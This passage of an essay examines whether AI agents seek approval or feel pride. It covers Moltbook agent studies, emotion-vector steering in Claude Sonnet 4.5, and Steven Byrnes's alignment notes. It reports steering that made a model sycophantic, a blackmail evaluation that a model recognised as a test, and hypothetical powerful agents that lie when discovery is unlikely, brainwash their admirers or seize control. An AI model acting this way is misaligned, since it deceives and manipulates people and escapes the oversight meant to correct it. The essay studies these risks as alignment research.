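*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) finds a clear rank order, in which a small minority of agents have most of the followers. Karma and follower counts have a correlation of 0.43, which the study interprets as a sign of trust between agents. The correlation may instead come from the agents' instructions. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes instructions that tell agents on the site to comment on three posts, upvote whatever they find interesting and follow anyone they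 have upvoted several times. If agents obeyed this last rule, those that earned karma through repeated upvotes would automatically gain followers.

Some agents express an interest in status. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) lists the profiles of agents central to the network, including one that reads "The King of Moltbook" and another that mentions "speedrunning Moltbook karma". But a person may have suggested these aims, in which case the model may be playing a character it was given.

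Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, looked for signs that approval changes behaviour, using records of 148,000 agents from the site's first month. For about 45,000 agents with positive karma, they found the most upvoted post and calculated

$$\frac{\text{number of posts after the most upvoted one}}{\text{total number of posts}}$$

They treat a result above 0.5 as a sign that the upvotes made the agent post more, and report that the effect is strongest among agents with high karma. But the measure doesn't account for how much time falls before and after the success. An agent that posts once a day for 30 days and has its biggest success on day 3 scores 0.9, even though its pace never changed. Bursts of activity could also distort the result. A token-trading scheme accounted for 57% of all posts in the data, with more than 356,000 on 9 February alone.

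Feng and colleagues also report that agents' posts matched their stated personas less well after their most upvoted post, but the match was declining anyway. Among agents active for at least a week, average similarity to the persona fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. The match also had little room to fall, since only 5.8% of posts resembled their author's persona closely enough to pass a threshold that 5% of random pairings would pass.

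In communities unrelated to the trading scheme, 305 of the agents' 886 posts discussing it were complaints. The agents look like they were enforcing a norm, but they could easily have been imitating human forums, which are full of complaints about spam.

None of these Moltbook studies separates the three sources. A better experiment would run three copies of such a site with the same agents and instructions, one with real votes, one with random votes, and one with the scoreboard hidden. If agents chase approval because of the scoreboard, they should stop when it is hidden.

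In October 2025, the organisers of AI Village, a project in which several AI agents work online, told the agents to choose their own goals and set them no competition. AI Digest's summary, *Choose your own goal!* (2025), describes generative art, news digests and NASA bots, but mentions no attempt to gain rank. However, the trial was small, lasted only five days and wasn't designed to look for such attempts.

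### Looking for pride inside a model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for the concepts of 171 emotions, including pride:

1. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, about a character who feels it, without using the word itself.
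2. The researchers recorded the network's activity as it processed the stories, and averaged it for each emotion.
3. They subtracted the average across all emotions and removed patterns that were also common in neutral text.

This produced an "emotion vector" for each word, a pattern whose strength the researchers could measure in any other text. The "proud" vector makes words such as "proud" and "pride" more likely and words such as "desperate" and "blamed" less likely. In one conversation where a user wrote excitedly about getting to talk to an AI, the "proud" vector was active mainly during the model's reply.

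This is good evidence that the model represents pride as a concept and applies it to its own side of a conversation, but it doesn't show pride in the sense of a rewarding response to something others value. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and they work the same way for the user, the assistant and characters in a story. The researchers found no lasting emotional state specific to the assistant. They also stress that their results don't show that the model feels anything.

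The emotion vectors can still affect behaviour. The researchers strengthened or weakened some of them while the model was running, a technique called steering. Strengthening "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, while weakening them made it harsher. Steering with the "proud" vector would connect it to pride as a motive only if it made the model favour acts that others admire, not just made it more cheerful.

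One of the model's stated preferences sounds a little like a desire for prestige. When it chose between pairs of activities, "be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465 on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, while formatting data into tables scored 1,374. But a model that has learned to act as a helpful assistant might well prefer being trusted even if it had no interest in its own standing.

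Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the finished model with its base model, a control that most of the other studies lack. The emotion vectors worked similarly in both. Preferences were also similar, except that the finished model showed a weaker preference for harmful tasks. This suggests that the emotion concepts, probably including pride, come mostly from learning to predict text.

Later training changed how the model responded to admiration. When a user called it wise and "basically perfect", the base model said it was flattered but denied being perfect. The finished model said such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". Vectors for happiness and excitement became weaker, and those for unease became stronger. Later training can therefore make a model appear less fond of praise, as well as more. The discomfort is no better evidence of modesty than the earlier reply was of vanity, since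 the model learned to write both.

Even this comparison is an imperfect test of imitation. The base model described itself as an assistant made by Anthropic when asked another question, so it had presumably learned from text about or by AI assistants as well as from ordinary human writing. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025), which steers emotion in other models across several languages, suggests tracking how representations of emotion develop during the first stage of training. That could show whether a concept of pride appears before the model has learned much about assistants.

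Comparing watched and unwatched behaviour raises a different problem, because a model may suspect that any scenario is a test. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a blackmail experiment because the final version recognised the scenario as an evaluation so readily that it never blackmailed anyone. A model that seeks approval could likewise behave well in a supposedly private setting because it suspects it is being watched.

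### Societies driven only by curiosity

The workshop paper *Wu-Wei in the Machine* (2025) proposes societies of generative agents driven only by curiosity, with no external rewards or set goals. The abstract cites earlier simulations in which agents organised events or found new uses for tools, but it reports no new experiment.

If agents in such a society began to compete for admiration, curiosity would be only one possible cause. The virtual infants in the experiments by Doyle and colleagues started with no knowledge of caregivers, whereas language models have already learned from a vast amount of text about people who want to be admired. Removing external rewards would not remove that knowledge or the effects of any earlier training on approval. To test whether curiosity contributed, the researchers would need to run the same agents without the curiosity drive and check whether they competed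 less.

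## What a drive for approval would do in a powerful agent

When GPT-4o began to flatter its users, OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It might be impossible to withdraw an agent powerful enough to deceive people without getting caught, or to change what they think. A strong drive for approval could make such an agent very dangerous. But a good deal of human decency seems to depend on caring what others think, so the same drive might also keep a powerful agent decent.

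Steven Byrnes considers both possibilities in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He imagines that researchers have built "brain-like AGI", a future AI that learns and plans much like a human brain. It is already powerful and lies whenever lying benefits it. Its programmers want to know what reward function to give it instead.

### Why a designer might want it

Byrnes expects that an agent trained by reinforcement learning will care about approval only if a programmer writes that into its reward function. He thinks rewarding good behaviour wouldn't be enough. If a programmer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, he thinks the robot would learn to want people to notice it following the rules, and would be ready to deceive them.

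Byrnes estimates, without giving a source, that about 99% of people, by contrast, take pride in following norms and are willing to enforce them. Police forces and tax offices can survive a few crooks because their honest colleagues outnumber them. If officials obeyed rules only when doing so benefited them, a society would need rules that nobody could gain by breaking, even by conspiring, and he thinks people have no hope of inventing such rules. A large population of capable agents without pride would create the same problem.

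Sympathy alone wouldn't make an agent safe either. An agent that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. Most people would object, and Byrnes wants the agent to care that they object. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has remarked that when normal people find that someone dislikes their help, they try to help in a different way. Byrnes attributes this reaction to Approval Reward.

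He wouldn't copy every human instinct. The circuit he proposes also makes people enjoy an enemy's suffering, which a programmer could prevent in an agent by fixing the circuit's friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". But the circuit detects other people's feelings by briefly simulating them, so an agent that had never felt spite might misread people who do. A reader doubted that designers could separate friendliness from hostility at all, and expected more capable systems to resist the attempt more strongly.

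The agent could learn sympathy by watching videos, but it could learn to want approval only by talking to people who could judge it. Unlike parents, designers could control whose approval the agent valued, by using software that recognises particular people.

### Wanting to be admired

People who want admiration can earn it or get it by deception. A far more capable agent could also alter the people whose admiration it wants. Byrnes's worst case is an agent that brainwashes people into adoring it, then alters their brains so that they can adore it more intensely than any human can now.

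Changing when approval counts wouldn't solve this problem. An agent that cared only about immediate approval would give people convincing answers, whether or not the answers were right. If it cared only about their eventual approval, it would have a reason to take control of them in the meantime.

Many people who crave admiration still behave tolerably, perhaps because they might get caught if they didn't. Suppose a deception would bring admiration worth $G$ points, discovery would cost $L$ points, and the probability of discovery is $q$. The deception is then worth

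$$G - qL$$

If $G$ is 1 and $L$ is 50, lying is worthwhile only when the probability of discovery is below 2%. People can seldom be that sure of going undiscovered, but a powerful agent often could be. The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue therefore thinks Approval Reward produces cooperation only among people of roughly equal power, who can catch and shame one another.

Making the agent more afraid of discovery may only delay the problem, because the agent could wait until it had a very good plan. A reader of the notes preferred a proposal by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley to make AI systems so averse to risk that they would choose a small, certain payment over a chance of taking over. Byrnes replied that this works only while people control what the agent gets. An agent that needs approval for its plans does best by proposing ones people will like, but if they let it act unchecked,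 it can take what it wants without risk. The reader answered that cooperation would still be at least as safe for the agent as rebellion, and the two of them didn't settle the matter.

Power can distort approval even without deception. Byrnes observes that powerful people tend to surround themselves with flatterers, partly because they can choose their company and partly because their subordinates badly want an important person's approval. He also lists ways people avoid the sting of disapproval, such as ignoring critics, deciding that they don't matter or treating them as enemies. A powerful agent might do the same. Fixing the circuit at "friend" would only stop it from treating critics as enemies.

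### Taking pride in the act

Pride could restrain an agent that doesn't fear discovery, because pride affects how the agent feels about a plan while deciding whether to carry it out. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes gives the example of Alex, who is proud of his honesty and admires Hugh, who also values honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking him more honest than he is, and Hugh would be impressed later. But when Alex considers the plan, he imagines Hugh reacting to it *now*, appalled. That makes the plan feel bad, so Alex is likely to drop it.

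Adam Smith distinguished in a similar way between wanting praise and wanting to deserve it. Byrnes connects the idea with work by Abram Demski, who compared two ways for an agent to go wrong and a similar remedy for each:

- **Tampering with its own goals.** If an agent tries to get the highest possible score from its utility function, which rates outcomes, it has a reason to rewrite the function. If it judges each plan by the function it has now, rewriting the function will usually score badly.
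- **Tampering with a person.** If an agent tries to get the highest possible rating from a person, it has a reason to deceive or brainwash them. If it judges each plan by what that person would think of it now, brainwashing will usually score badly.

Alex applies the second remedy with an imaginary Hugh. Someone who tries to live up to a cartoon hero does too, and in that case there is nobody to manipulate. (Byrnes's pessimist points out that some people write fan fiction in which the hero compliments them.)

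The remedy for tampering with people comes from Christiano's earlier proposal for "approval-directed agents". Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an overseer who rates the agent's actions. The overseer can hypothetically use powerful computers, many assistants and a lot of time to decide each rating, and the agent can help prepare a better overseer for its successor. Byrnes likes the aim but doesn't think Christiano's training method, iterated distillation and amplification (the "IDA" of his title), would work very well.

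Demski identified two problems with building such an agent. A real person couldn't inspect the billions or trillions of plans it would consider, so the agent would need a learned substitute for that person, which might be wrong. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent had this problem when it learned from too little praise. The substitute would also be limited by what the person knows. If the agent were inventing a new technology, the imagined Hugh might not understand the plan well enough to have an opinion. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the human example can help with these problems.

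Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects several doubts about whether approval-directed agents are a separate kind of agent. One is that an agent choosing whichever action gets the most approval is still maximising a score, which carries the usual dangers. Byrnes acknowledges that Alex's pride is only one of several motives, and that the others may outweigh it.

One reader asked what would correct imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good. He also couldn't think of anyone working in philosophy or long-term strategy whose main motive was the approval of fictional or historical figures. Byrnes replied that he wasn't offering a plan, and that if even a few people sometimes act from such pride, brains must be capable of it. This answers the objection that the motive is rare, but doesn't explain what would correct it.

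Another reader worried that an AI system might start wanting the approval of its own copies, so that its values drifted along with theirs. Designers might prevent this by controlling whom the agent admires, provided it didn't later modify itself to undo their choice. Byrnes thinks the agent wouldn't want to undo his plans if they work at all, but he admits he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

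### Whether pride survives unequal power

Byrnes's pessimist, who doubts that pride can last without real contact, argues that people with unchecked power over others also start behaving badly. His optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, remained fairly sane and humble. Neither cites any studies. Byrnes also says that Lee's power was not absolute, which weakens the example.

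The optimist's other reply, that an AI needn't share the human need for contact, is only a hope, since nobody has identified the feature of the brain responsible. The pessimist has a more definite reason for doubt. An agent learns from experience which acts feel honest or shameful, and designers would have to choose between two risks:

- **The agent keeps learning from people's reactions.** Sooner or later it meets new situations in which people approve of the wrong things, and it learns to value those things.
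- **The agent stops learning from them.** Its feelings stay the same while the world and its own ideas change, until they no longer apply to the right things.

Byrnes leans towards letting the agent keep learning, as people do. To reduce the risk at first, he would have it think and give advice instead of deploying new technology, though he concedes that hard thinking alone could change its ideas a great deal. He has reasons for choosing this over the other bad option, but they don't ensure that the agent's pride would last.

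Byrnes is more confident about his own honesty, which he attributes to his self-image rather than fear of getting caught. A reader suggested that he might be comfortable annoying people with honest disagreement because he expects them to agree eventually, in which case he would still be counting on approval. Byrnes also acknowledges that people can feel uneasy about misbehaving in secret because the situation resembles earlier ones in which they got caught, much as they might feel nervous about a giant spider in a sealed box. This unease might fade in an agent that never got caught.

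Byrnes concludes that some forms of pride can survive extreme differences in power, but only if the agent acquires them in the right way. His evidence is introspection by someone who has never had that much power.

### When goals compete with pride

Even if the agent's pride lasted, its other goals might override it. An agent that wanted everyone to feel blissful and also wanted to respect social norms could gradually change the norms until people accepted being put on heroin drips. It might do this without ever breaking a norm or even intending the result.

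Byrnes's optimist replies that a proud agent with foresight would notice what it was doing and disapprove. Human culture drifts because nobody directs it, but a single very powerful agent could plan ahead. The pessimist objects that pride was supposed to be safe because it concerned the act itself, and now the optimist wants it to cover distant consequences too. The optimist answers that an agent could take pride in its whole life story, including how it treats people today and what future it helps bring about. This ideal is coherent, but the pessimist points out that these aims will sometimes conflict, and nothing guarantees that the agent will give enough weight to the future.

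A small extension of the earlier calculation shows why the balance matters. Suppose pride makes any deception cost the agent a further $c$ points, whether or not anyone finds out:

$$G - qL - c$$

With made-up values of 50 for $L$ and 2 for $c$, the results are:

| Case | Gain, $G$ | Probability of discovery, $q$ | Worth without pride | Worth with pride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person tells a lie | 1 | 5% | −1.5 | −3.5 |
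| A powerful agent tells the same lie | 1 | 0.01% | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| A powerful agent alters people's minds | 100 | 0.01% | 100.0 | 98.0 |

Pride stops the powerful agent from telling an ordinary lie, but a fixed amount of pride isn't enough when the reward for misbehaving is much larger. Pride could still work if worse acts felt worse, as they probably would for Alex, who would imagine Hugh being far more appalled by brainwashing than by a fib. That bad feeling would have to grow at least as fast as the temptation.

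Byrnes's optimist argues that a suitable balance between sympathy and pride must exist. Extremely strong sympathy would override every other motive and extremely weak sympathy would have no effect, so some setting in between should let both sympathy and pride influence the agent. The pessimist accepts this argument, though not as airtight, and notes that nobody knows the right setting. A setting that worked for a weak agent might also fail once the agent gained power, because it would have more opportunities.

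### Whose approval would count

The agent also has to recognise which beings to care about. If it saw people as most people see bacteria, neither their suffering nor their disapproval would trouble it. If it cared about teddy bears, it might spend resources on them that people need. Byrnes thinks even humans withhold empathy from some people when feeling it would be unpleasant. A reader added that an agent might care less about people the further they were from it, geographically or ideologically.

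Caring about too many things carries an additional danger in an agent that wants admiration. If the agent counted a simple program as a person, it could create millions of admirers without having to please any human. Byrnes compares this to people becoming addicted to flattering digital friends.

As a remedy, he proposes building detectors for human faces and speech, and tuning the agent to care about people rather than animals. Whether the agent treated animals well would then depend on whether people wanted it to. Such detectors seem feasible, but they don't guarantee that the agent will come to care about the right beings as it learns.

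### Being honest or seeming honest

An agent that learned its standards by pleasing an admired person, Hugh, might learn to win his approval rather than to be honest. Honest and dishonest acts can both please Hugh, so the common factor in the agent's successes is his approval. Byrnes thinks that seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how the agent comes across. Designers could try to stop this learning after the agent became honest and before it discovered deception, but Byrnes doubts that honesty would come first.

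Byrnes therefore prefers the desire-first route, in which a dislike of confusion grows into pride in finding and sharing the truth. The resulting agent would have read-only access to books and websites and would tell people its views on the dangers of more powerful AI, even if they didn't want to hear them. He wants the agent to be disagreeable because people often consider it unkind to keep pressing someone who is wrong.

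This is his favourite plan, although he expects it to fail. It relies on a kind of cross-talk between thoughts that he doesn't yet understand, and he calls the design "crazy and convoluted". He adds that it may look that way only because nobody has found a simpler explanation of it.

### If nobody planned the motive

An agent could also come to seek approval without this design work. Byrnes accepts that language models show some signs of caring about approval because they imitate people. Researchers disagree about whether this would last in more powerful models, and he takes no side because he doesn't expect language models to lead to AGI.

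The outlook is worse if an agent seeks approval only as a means of gaining control. Such an agent would be pleasant and helpful while it depended on people, but it would have no pride to hold it back when nobody could catch it. As its power grew, it would need their approval less. An agent that maximises empowerment gains as much from people who reliably despise it as from people who reliably respect it, so it would have no particular reason to make people adore it. It might still want to make them more predictable, or restrict them if they got in its way.

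An agent that wanted only control might have no use for people once it could do everything for itself. An agent that wanted admiration for its own sake would at least need someone to admire it, but that is poor protection for people, since the agent might alter its admirers or replace them with artificial ones.

While both agents were weak, they could behave almost identically. A devaluation test, which checks whether an agent still tries to please people once their approval brings it nothing, could help tell them apart. But an agent that kept trying could be driven by pride, a desire for admiration or habit, so the experimenter would also need to check how it behaves when it can deceive people without getting caught. Both tests would be most useful before the agent was capable enough to recognise them and adjust its behaviour.
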